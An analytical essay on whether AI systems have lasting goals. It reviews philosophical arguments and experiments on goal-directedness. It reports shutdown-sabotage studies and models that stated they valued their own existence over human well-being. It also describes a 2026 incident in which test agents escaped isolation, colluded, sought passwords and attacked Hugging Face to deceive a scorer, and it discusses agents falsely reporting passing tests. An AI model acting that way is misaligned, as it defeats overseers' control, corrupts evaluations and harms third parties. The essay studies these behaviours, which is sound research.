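Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, emphasizes survival instead. Organisms have to keep rebuilding themselves from what they find around them, which is why food and injury matter to them. He argues that nothing matters in this way to a machine, even one with a body, so any intelligence it shows belongs to its makers. AI could still be dangerous, in his view, because engineers who want complete autonomy may have to build something like an organism, and its goals could then conflict with their own.

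A thermostat has nothing at stake, and a chess engine is no worse off if it loses. However, both the engine and the language model can have a history of selection. Häggström, in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, describes how chess programs improve their scoring rules by playing many fast games against versions of themselves and keeping the values that win. Boudry answers, following the researcher Eric Drexler, that training selects parameters and procedures, not whole systems that have to survive. Training does differ from evolution in this way, and the difference shows that a history of selection and a stake in the outcome are separate requirements, since training can provide the first without the second.

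Neither requirement helps much in deciding whether a system is dangerous now. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, creating an exact copy of him. The copy has no evolutionary history, so on a strictly historical account it has no goals, even though it behaves just as Davidson would. A copy of a hungry tiger created the same way would also have no goals on this account, but it would still be dangerous.

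A system's history is still useful as evidence about its goals. We expect an ordinary tiger to hunt because we know how tigers evolved, and the details of an AI system's training may similarly indicate what it is likely to pursue.

### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle set the most demanding condition, that the system be conscious. In a 2014 review of Bostrom's book, he dismissed the danger of computers setting out to kill us, because computers have no beliefs, desires or motivations. He argued that a malicious superintelligence would be a threat only if its malice were real, and that "[w]ithout consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real."

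The review builds on an argument Searle published in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book for answering Chinese questions with Chinese symbols. The answers convince people outside that the person knows Chinese, but the person understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer only follows rules for symbols, and that this is not enough for understanding.

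In an exchange with Luciano Floridi in The New York Review of Books, Searle argued that even a temperature gauge contains information only in a derivative sense, which depends on conscious minds. On this view, a thermostat does not register that the room is cold. Searle said much the same about Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, arguing that only Kasparov was playing chess, since Deep Blue was not conscious of anything. By the same reasoning, a language-model agent that repairs a program has no desire to do so.

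The Chinese room argument is controversial, but one can accept it and still reject what Searle says about risk. Häggström does this by introducing "z-desires" (z for "zombie"), structures in an unconscious machine that have the same effects as desires in a conscious person. A chess program that tunes its own scoring can form a z-desire to put both rooks on the c-file in certain positions, although no programmer specified this. A machine with a z-desire to wipe out humanity would be as dangerous as one with a real desire to do so. Häggström adds that Searle himself accepted that a computer could in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain.

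Searle could have avoided this reply by claiming that no machine can plan as well as a person unless it is conscious. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), allows that we don't understand consciousness well enough to rule that out. But the Chinese room argument doesn't support the claim. If the claim were true, a machine that could plan as well as a person would be conscious, so Searle would lose his reason for dismissing the danger.

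Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, quotes a remark from the same review that what matters in building an artificial brain is the inner processes, not the behaviour. This may be right for someone who wants to create a mind. For someone who wants to avoid harm, as Hibbard replies, it is backwards. MIRI gives the example of the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of defective code. No one needed to ask whether the software had real desires. (The example shows only that unconscious software can do damage, not that it can pursue a goal against people who are trying to stop it.)

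Bostrom had anticipated the objection. His book left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious, and he wrote in a footnote that whether a machine could have "true intentionality" seemed irrelevant to the book's concerns. MIRI points out that the review mentions neither passage. Consciousness would still matter because we might have moral obligations to a conscious machine.

The four accounts give these results:

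| Account | Thermostat | Chess engine | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Barely | Has a goal | Has a goal, but it may be unclear which |
| Internal state | At most a goal about its thermometer | Has a goal | Probably has one, but it is hard to locate |
| Interests or selection | Nothing at stake | Selected in training, nothing at stake | Selected in training, nothing at stake |
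| Consciousness (Searle) | No goal | No goal | No goal |

Premises 2 and 3 are about what a system will do, so they require only that it have a goal in one of the first two senses. But both senses are weak enough to apply to a chess engine, which does not resist being switched off.

### Boudry's two senses of "goal"

Boudry thinks this weakness causes the trouble. In his view, people use the word "goal" for two very different things. An evolved creature's goals are drives that stay the same across contexts, and they come with a sense of self and a deep impulse to survive. A programmed system's goals are narrow, short-sighted targets that depend on the context and involve neither.

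He is right that we can't infer that a system has a survival instinct just because it has a target. But his two categories combine several properties that don't have to occur together. A person can have a narrow goal that lasts ten minutes, such as finishing a crossword. The imaginary iron producer has a programmed target that covers half the planet. A target's origin doesn't determine how broad it is, how long the system pursues it or what the system will do to reach it.

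Boudry also argues that a language model which receives no questions will "just sit there impassively until the end of time." This is true of the model alone, but in an agent, a surrounding program keeps calling the model until the task is finished. Developers decide whether that program waits for people. If someone sets it to check a company's accounts every night, the system will act without waiting for a new request, and it doesn't need to develop a drive to do so.

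A reader of Boudry's essay objected that agents already pursue goals for about an hour at a time, and that this period doubles roughly every seven months. These figures are out of date. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. This means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. The estimate shows that "short-sighted" is becoming a worse description of what agents can do, but not that they keep any goal once the task is over.

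Drexler's observation that many AI products are loose collections of models helps Boudry more. One product may start dozens of models for brief jobs and then stop them, so there is no lasting individual to have a drive. But the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organizations are agents in their own right. A company can pursue a takeover for years while its employees come and go, as long as its plans and records survive. A collection of models might do the same if it shares a plan and a memory, but would not if it discards both after each job.

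### Deception with and without a stake

Deception shows how much the choice of definition matters. According to Boudry, to deceive in the biological sense is to transmit false information strategically to benefit one's own survival or reproduction. The deceiver must gain something at the expense of the deceived. He therefore thinks a language model only appears to deceive, just as a chatbot that declares its love only appears to have romantic feelings.

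Peter Park and colleagues define deception functionally in *AI deception* (2024), as the systematic creation of false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. Their definition does not require the system literally to have beliefs or goals.

Pluribus, a poker program that beat leading professionals in 2019, illustrates the difference. It learned to bluff by playing against copies of itself. Suppose a player with a worthless hand bets $100 to win a pot that already contains $100. If opponents fold 60 percent of the time, the bluff earns $20 on average (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100). If they fold only 40 percent of the time, it loses $20 on average. A program trained to win money will learn to bluff in the first case and not in the second. The program has nothing at stake, so by the biological definition it does not deceive its opponents, even though they lose money to its bluffs.

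The biological definition also excludes much of what we call deception between people. Someone who lies to keep a surprise party secret is not trying to survive or reproduce.

A risk analyst needs the functional definition because it helps predict when a system that has misled people will do so again. Suppose an agent reports that a program passed every test when it failed one. The agent may have misread the result, in which case clearer output should fix the problem. It may be imitating the kind of report that usually follows such work. Or it may have learned in training that reports of success earn approval. In the last case, closer checking could teach it either to be honest or to hide failures better, depending on what the checkers notice. Knowing whether the agent has a stake in its own survival does not help us tell these cases apart.

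Boudry accepts that AI systems that mimic deceptive people are worrying enough, but he denies that they deceive to serve selfish goals. His opponents in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had suggested that AI systems might soon use deception to gain leverage over people, and he is right that evidence of false statements does not establish this. A system could mislead its users just to get a good rating on one task. To find out whether it has a larger aim, researchers have to check whether its false statements in different tasks all serve the same end.

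### Two formal tests

Computer scientists have tried to make these ideas precise enough to test. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. One of its examples is a mouse that can go left or right on an icy floor to look for cheese. If the ice became so slippery that setting off to the left usually took the mouse to the right, the mouse would set off the other way. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider.

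Kenton and colleagues also separate what an agent seeks for its own sake from what it seeks as a means. The mouse's position is only a means, because the mouse would have no reason to adjust to the ice if its position didn't affect whether it got the cheese.

Whether something counts as an agent can depend on what one includes in the system. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room is cold, so it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues accept that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same about many systems trained by rewards. The finished system's responses may be fixed, but training in a different environment would have produced different ones.

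Boudry's moth also can't change its wings if predators stop being fooled, but over many generations its descendants may look different. The lineage adapts, not the individual moth, just as a trained system may adapt only during training. On this test, the moth and the AI system are more alike than Boudry's definition of deception suggests.

A language-model agent can sometimes pass the test without further training. Suppose its developers swap two commands, so that the one that saved files now deletes them and vice versa, and mention this in the instructions. If the agent then uses the other command to save a file, it has adapted to a change in the effects of its actions. A chess engine is less flexible. It would adapt if someone changed the rules stored in its program, which it uses to calculate the result of each move, but not if the players only agreed on new rules among themselves.

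Passing the test is a matter of yes or no, whereas Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a measure with degrees. They build on Dennett's idea that a system has a goal to the extent that the goal helps us predict it. To apply their measure, one takes a candidate goal and predicts that the system will favour actions that serve it, while allowing for mistakes and otherwise assuming as little as possible. One then compares this prediction with a random guess. For a single choice among n options, the score is:

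average of log₂(probability that the prediction gave to the chosen action) − log₂(1/n)

The prediction in this formula is the best one that the candidate goal allows. For example, suppose a mouse chooses between two squares and knows which one has the cheese. If it always goes to the cheese, the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 1, and the score is 0 − (−1) = 1 bit. If it goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best prediction gives the two choices probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the score is 0.8 × log₂(0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2) + 1, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that chooses at random scores zero.

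The measure reproduces Dennett's judgments quite well. A thermostat has two options, on and off, so it can score at most 1 bit for each choice. A chess engine that always finds the single best move among 32 legal ones scores 5 bits. A lectern has one option, so it scores log₂(1), or 0 bits.

A high score for one goal does not rule out others. If an agent has always repaired the program honestly, "make it work" and "make the tests pass" predict its past behaviour equally well, so they receive the same score. The two goals would lead to different actions only when the agent could pass the tests by cheating. An agent that behaved well because it was being watched would also get a misleading score for the goal of behaving well. Investigators therefore have to choose situations where the goals they are comparing would lead to different actions.

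The score is also hard to calculate exactly in practice, because doing so requires a model of how each action affects the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues have such a model for the small simulated worlds in which they tested their method, but nobody has one for an agent that sends emails and moves money.

### Krier and the AI Futures Project

The dispute over goals resurfaced in July 2026, after the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. The news site Semafor reports that the group wants the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier AI research. Séb Krier, who works at Google, published nine objections to the plan, and the seventh was about the plan's picture of AI.

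Krier calls this picture the "Sand God" view. He questions the assumption that AI systems have drives or are inherently misaligned, meaning that their goals conflict with what people want. He asks whether advanced abilities "must arrive packaged as a unitary entity with drives of its own", but does not claim that AI will remain weak. He prefers Drexler's alternative.

In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project asks how one should talk about AI systems' behaviour if one can't speak of them as having drives. It points out that people who build AI at the leading companies also use words like "motivations", and it defends the practice as "useful and predictive", explicitly appealing to the intentional stance. On "unitary", it replies that Plan A describes many AI systems with many different goals.

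Boudry thinks this misreads Krier, and he is probably right. "Unitary" can mean that there is only one AI system, or that each system has one stable set of goals. Krier's phrase about how abilities are "packaged" fits the second meaning better, and in that sense many AI systems could exist and each be unitary.

The appeal to the intentional stance is a good defence of mental language but a poor answer to Krier's objection. Suppose the same model keeps a company's accounts in the morning and teaches algebra in the afternoon. We might predict its behaviour well by assuming that it first wants the accounts to balance and later wants the student to understand equations, or by assuming that it wants influence over people all day and uses both jobs to get it. Both assumptions attribute wants to the model, but only the second involves the lasting drive that Krier doubts. The reply links to an earlier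 explanation of the group's reasoning about AI goals, but describes that explanation as mostly obsolete.

Krier's position is incomplete too. Even if advanced AI need not consist of unitary agents, developers may still build them. A company may want an assistant that remembers its projects and pursues them for months, which would be closer to a unitary agent than a model that starts afresh with each request. To decide between the two views, we need to know whether one set of goals predicts what a system does across unrelated tasks better than the instructions for each task do.

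## What do experiments show about goals in current AI systems?

To find out whether an AI system has lasting goals or only carries out whatever task it receives, researchers need situations in which the two kinds of system would behave differently. Psychologists have long designed such situations for animals, which can't say what they want. Language models readily produce statements about what they want, but these may have nothing to do with how they then act.

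### Goals and habits in animals

A rat may press a lever because it wants the food that follows, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the movement. The two look the same as long as the rat is hungry. In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson told them apart by making the food unattractive after training and then checking whether the rats still pressed, a method called outcome devaluation.

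*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a common version of the test. An animal learns to press a lever for food pellets and to pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter then lets it eat as many pellets as it likes before offering it the lever and the chain again. An animal that acts for the sake of the outcome should now prefer the chain, while an animal acting from habit should use both as before. Neither action produces food during this test because, as *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* explains, feedback would allow further learning. If a rat stopped pressing after receiving an unwanted pellet, the experimenter couldn't tell whether it had foreseen the result.

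Adams discovered that rats respond to devaluation after moderate training but not after very long training, according to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. People may change in a similar way. *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* gives the example of someone who goes to the bar at a party to feel more lively. After enough parties, the setting alone may prompt them to go, whether or not they still want a drink. But *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments, carried out between 2011 and 2016, that failed to create habits in people through long practice. If a result from rats doesn't transfer easily to people, we should be careful about applying it to machines.

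An older distinction from psychology and linguistics also helps with interpreting such tests. Competence is what someone is able to do, and performance is what they actually do on a given occasion. A tired speaker makes grammatical mistakes but still knows the grammar. Similarly, an agent that misses its target may have the goal but lack the skill, or have the skill and not use it.

The other is Morgan's canon, the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan's 1894 rule that researchers should not explain behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one is enough. Morgan watched his dog learn, by accident and repetition, to open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. A passer-by who saw the dog do this might have thought it understood latches. The canon is harder to apply to language models because we don't know which of their abilities are the lower ones. For a neural network, imitating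 a human planner may be as complicated as planning.

### A devaluation test for an AI agent

Experimenters can also devalue an outcome just by telling people it is now worthless. *Exploring Habits in Anorexia Nervosa* describes the slips-of-action task, in which participants learn to press a left or right button in response to certain cues, and each correct response earns a particular picture and a reward. The experimenter then tells them which pictures have lost their value. Someone with strong habits will keep responding to the cues for those pictures.

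A researcher could run a similar test on an AI agent. Suppose an agent that keeps a shop's records runs two commands every day, one to produce a sales summary for the accountant and one to produce a stock list for the warehouse. The researcher then adds a message that the accountant has left and nobody will read the summaries. The message doesn't mention either command, and the agent gets no feedback afterwards. If the agent drops the first command and keeps the second, its behaviour depends on the value of the outcome. If it runs both, it may just be continuing a pattern. The researcher could send the message after 5 days in some runs and after 200 in others, to see whether long repetition makes the agent less sensitive to the change.

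An agent that overlooked the message would also run both commands, so the researcher would have to check that the agent had noticed it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn about a similar mistake in research on people, where a devaluation that doesn't fully work makes goal-directed actions look like habits. A language model might also disbelieve the message because it suspects a test.

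The same method could show whether the program-repairing agent from the previous section has the goal of producing a working program or only of passing the tests. A researcher could tell the agent that nobody will run the tests. The agent would still have a reason to fix the fault if its goal was a working program, but not if its goal was only to pass the tests.

### Do models try their best?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned the distinction between competence and performance into a measurement. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They object that earlier measures, including MacDermott's, often treat it as the same thing as success at the task, so that an incompetent agent looks unmotivated. Their own formula compares an agent with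 what it could have done:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means that the agent used its full ability, even if the result was poor, and a score of 0 means that it did no better than chance.

The experiments used a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10 percent. If two blocks are 9.5 and 10 centimetres high, a model that measures each of them once will pick the shorter one more than a third of the time. Measuring each block 25 times reduces this to less than 4 percent.

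To find out what a model could have done, Everitt and colleagues also gave it the parts of the task separately. They asked it just to estimate a block's height, recorded its errors, and simulated the towers that a builder with those errors would choose. Suppose that there are five blocks. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the best two make one of 17.5. If a model's measuring skill should allow it to reach 17.3 but its towers average only 16.5, its score is 1.5 / 2.3, or about 0.65. (The last two heights are made up.)

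In other tasks, the model had to plan two towers of nearly equal height, or build them while the program randomly altered a fifth of the model's actions and sometimes inserted irrelevant Wikipedia passages. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

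The order of the models stayed roughly the same across the tasks, which suggests that the score measures a lasting property of a model and not just its reaction to one prompt. But the test covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a low score could mean that a model has either a weak goal or two conflicting ones. All eight models are old by now, and the experiments left out models that reason at length before acting, because these kept making up the block world's responses.

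*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of this sort with a search for the goal inside the network. The agent coped well when the researchers changed its surroundings without making the task harder, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first, but irrelevant objects that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The researchers also used probes, small programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity, to look for information about the goal before and after the agent reasoned. Probes could make the account of goals as internal states easier to apply. But finding this information doesn't show that the agent uses it, so researchers would also have to alter the information and see whether the behaviour changes.

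### Consistent preferences

Asking a model what it prefers is much easier than watching what it does. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They required 23 language models to choose between pairs of these outcomes, and presented each pair in both orders so that a tendency to pick the first option would not be mistaken for a preference.

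They then looked for a set of utilities, or numerical values, that would explain the answers. In their statistical model each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency. The probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ is the function that turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1 and y has an average utility of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the distance is 1 standard deviation and the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time. The better a single set of utilities predicts all the answers, the more consistent the preferences are.

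Mazeika and colleagues also measured how often models' preferences formed cycles. A person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea has preferences that no set of utilities can represent. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form such a cycle, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. In the largest models, less than 1 percent did. Larger models also had more definite preferences. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have developed value systems "in a meaningful sense", and reported that some models valued their own existence more than human well-being.

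The answers are clearly not random, but consistency is weak evidence of a goal. Someone can rank cities by population consistently without wanting any of them to grow. Similarly, a model could learn from its training text how people usually rank outcomes and reliably repeat that ranking, without the ranking affecting what it does in other tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet. To establish that the preferences are goals, researchers have to show that these preferences predict what the model does when nobody is asking about them.

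Khan and colleagues objected in 2025 that the preferences a model states shift with the wording of the question. Reversing the order of the options doesn't solve this problem, because the wording stays the same. A model might give one ranking when it has to choose and a different one when it may also answer that it has no preference. Each ranking could be free of cycles, but there would be no single set of values behind both. This matters for the dispute with Krier because a unitary agent should have much the same preferences however one asks about them.

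### Systematic and random errors

Another way to look for goals is to study what models do wrong. A system that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time, while a merely unreliable system should go wrong in many directions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used a standard formula from statistics to measure the difference:

error = bias² + variance

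Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely the answers spread around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A system that answers 12 every time has a squared error of 4, all from bias. A system that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has a squared error of 4, but all from variance. Hägele and colleagues calculate the share of the error that comes from variance, so the first system scores 0 and the second scores 1.

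Hägele and colleagues usually gave the same question to a model at least 30 times. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, software repair, and questions about safety. In all of these, the random share of the error grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions need more reasoning, they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were more random.

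The effect of model size was less clear. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors on easy questions were less random. On the hardest questions, the random share of error stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As the networks grew, variance came to account for most of their error. Hägele and colleagues expect that future AI failures will sometimes look like industrial accidents and are less likely to look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

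That forecast goes beyond the measurements, because the random share of a model's error can grow even as both bias and variance shrink. For example, if bias² falls from 20 to 5 and variance from 20 to 10, the random share rises from 50 to 67 percent. The amount of bias that remains may matter more than its share of the error, since an agent needs only one consistent bad goal to be dangerous.

An agent can also pursue one goal by different means. In the software tasks, Hägele and colleagues recorded which tests the finished code passed. By this measure, an agent that always tries to hide its failures, sometimes by deleting a test and sometimes by writing a false report, would look erratic. The study is better evidence that models often fail by accident than that they have no consistent aims.

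### Resistance to shutdown

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2025 that some models sabotaged attempts to switch them off. This result is more relevant to the standard argument than mistakes in a science quiz because, according to that argument, machines will resist shutdown.

In the tests, a model answered a series of simple questions, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, it learned that its next use of the command would start a script that shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions, which it could do only by interfering with the script. One of several versions of the instructions told the model to allow the shutdown even if it had not finished, and another added that this should take priority over "literally any other instruction". *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports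 that clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it in OpenAI's reasoning models.

Researchers at Google DeepMind looked for a simpler explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. They read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced during the test and found that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they told the model explicitly that allowing the shutdown was more important than the task, it stopped resisting. By Morgan's canon, if a confused attempt to follow instructions explains the behaviour, nobody needs to assume a wish to survive.

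The explanation fits Gemini well but may not fit every model, since Palisade had already tried a version of the instruction that gave the shutdown priority. The original instruction was not very ambiguous either. If a teacher asks pupils to hand in their papers when the bell rings, even if they haven't finished, a pupil who disables the bell has not misunderstood the request.

In a much larger follow-up study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade ran more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown, but the rates differed greatly between models and depended on the wording. Surprisingly, models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions,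 than when it was in the user's message. This sensitivity to wording and position is evidence against a strong, fixed drive to survive.

BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication, concludes that apparent shutdown resistance can have a mundane cause. It proposes testing whether models given clearer instructions resist again when the task seems more urgent or the shutdown looks like a technical fault.

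*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, but suggests that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models may be evidence *against* widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the claim that future systems will resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that they will do so when resisting would lead to an existential catastrophe. A model skipping a shutdown script to finish a quiz is much stronger evidence for the first claim than for the second.

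Google DeepMind's explanation removes the evidence for a survival instinct, but Gemini still showed the kind of behaviour that Bostrom predicted, because it kept itself running as a means of finishing its questions. This behaviour was easier to stop than in his scenario. A single sentence stopped it, whereas premise 4 of the standard argument requires a system that people can't correct. However, the sentence worked because the researchers already knew which conflict to resolve, while developers have to foresee such conflicts in situations they haven't yet seen.

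Researchers could investigate the dispute further with a devaluation test, in which they tell the model that nobody needs the remaining answers before they announce the shutdown. A model that resists only to finish the task would then have no reason to resist. If a model still resisted, the cause could be either a habit of finishing tasks or a goal of staying in operation. To tell these apart, researchers could let the model choose between finishing the questions just before a shutdown and staying on with nothing to do.

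### The comparison with ape-language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They find that researchers in both fields attribute human traits too readily, rely on anecdotes, and have no strong theory of what they are looking for.

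The best-known ape project shows how these faults can mislead. The psychologist Herbert Terrace raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who learned more than a hundred signs and often produced several in a row. Terrace at first thought Nim was forming sentences, but he withdrew the claim in 1979 after studying video recordings and seeing that Nim was largely copying signs his teachers had just made. Readers could not have learned this from a list of Nim's most impressive combinations, because it left out what the teachers were doing.

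The early shutdown tests had a similar weakness, since we can't tell from a striking example of sabotage how much the result depends on the prompt. But the later researchers did what Summerfield and colleagues recommend. Schlatter and colleagues ran many trials and varied the wording, and the Google DeepMind team tested a rival explanation. AI researchers can also start the same model from the same point thousands of times and change one sentence, whereas Terrace couldn't raise Nim again with different teachers.

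A defender of the scheming research could also reply that its purpose differs from Terrace's. Terrace wanted to know whether Nim had language, so the fact that Nim was copying defeated his claim. A safety researcher wants to know whether a model will sabotage a shutdown, and imitated sabotage would stop the shutdown script just as well. This reply justifies reporting the behaviour, but not calling it scheming, which implies strategy. Why the model behaves this way also affects predictions about what it will do next. If it is copying its prompt, changing the prompt should help, but a model with a hidden plan might find another way to avoid shutdown.

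### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 of their messages and files and about 1,300 records of their actions and written reasoning. Around 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI described as "highly persistent", and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

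Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve by the permitted method. They had found a shortcut to the right answers, but they expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject any answer that came from a shortcut. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer and hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. METR used AI agents to classify the reasons that 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour gave in their written reasoning, and an agent could have more than one.

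| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords and keys | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents expected the scorer to include a check that OpenAI had not set up. They would have passed just by submitting the answers from the shortcut. Their mistake is good evidence that their behaviour was goal-directed. If they had been following a fixed habit of submitting any correct answer, they would have finished on the first day. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to deal with a check that did not exist, so their actions depended on what they expected the outcome to be.

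The agents' goal is harder to identify. They were not trying to do the task as instructed, since the instructions allowed only one method and the agents often wrote that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found that ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, although one agent refused to take part and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data.

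A drive to survive is a poor predictor of what the agents did. Some took part in experiments that could end their own runs or ruin their chance of passing their tests, so that others could learn from the result. One went ahead after another agent asked it to accept "permadeath". Many volunteers thought they could no longer pass and so had little to lose. But another agreed under pressure even though it had a large budget left, which suggests that it was not just trying to pass its own test.

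The goal that fits best is to get passing scores for the whole group, by whatever means worked. It explains the interest in the scorer, the free sharing of discoveries and the sacrifices. It may have come from training, since a researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This is a narrow goal of the kind that Boudry attributes to programmed systems, but it led to a search for infrastructure and login details, which are useful for almost anything. Random error is a poor explanation, because more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined in. (These were not 533 independent decisions, though, since the agents were reading one another's messages.)

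The intentional stance therefore describes the attack well, but finding a goal that fits an event afterwards is easier than predicting the event. One of the investigators admitted in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they had not expected the attack. METR did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail, and the AI agents that produced it ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR also did not study whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

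The incident can't settle the dispute about unitary agents, because all the attackers were taking the same test. Lasting goals should also affect what the same models do in unrelated work. Researchers could give them ordinary tasks that they can finish honestly, leave a password where they can find it, and record how often they take it. If the agents took the password even when it didn't help with their task, their instructions would be a poor explanation for the behavior. If they took it only when they were stuck, the attack would look more like a dangerous way of pursuing assigned tasks.

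## Do drives for survival and power come only from evolution?

Critics of the standard argument think that drives for survival and power come from natural selection, so a machine that didn't evolve has no reason to develop them. Defenders reply that a machine doesn't need such drives, because anything that plans well will protect itself and gain power when that helps it reach its goal. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were willing to end their own runs, which we would not expect from a survival instinct. But most of them also looked for passwords and infrastructure, which are useful for almost any goal.

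### The evolutionary objection

People who warn about AI sometimes reason from animals to machines. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's speech at Davos in January. He said evolution has shown that "anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate", and that AI agents have shown they can acquire the will to survive. Even if he is right about evolution, that is not evidence that a machine wants to survive.

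Pinker attacked this kind of reasoning long before his debate with Aaronson. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence." He treated goals as separate from intelligence, as he would again in the debate. He argued that natural selection gave humans a desire to dominate through brain circuits that respond to testosterone. He found it telling that so few forecasters imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to rule anyone. Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), adapted from one of his books, compares the fear of AI with a fear that jet planes, having surpassed eagles at flying, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle.

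LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador make a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They describe intelligence as an adaptation that, like horns or claws, helps an animal survive but doesn't create the desire to dominate. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. The males are no more intelligent, but they fight over mates. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either.

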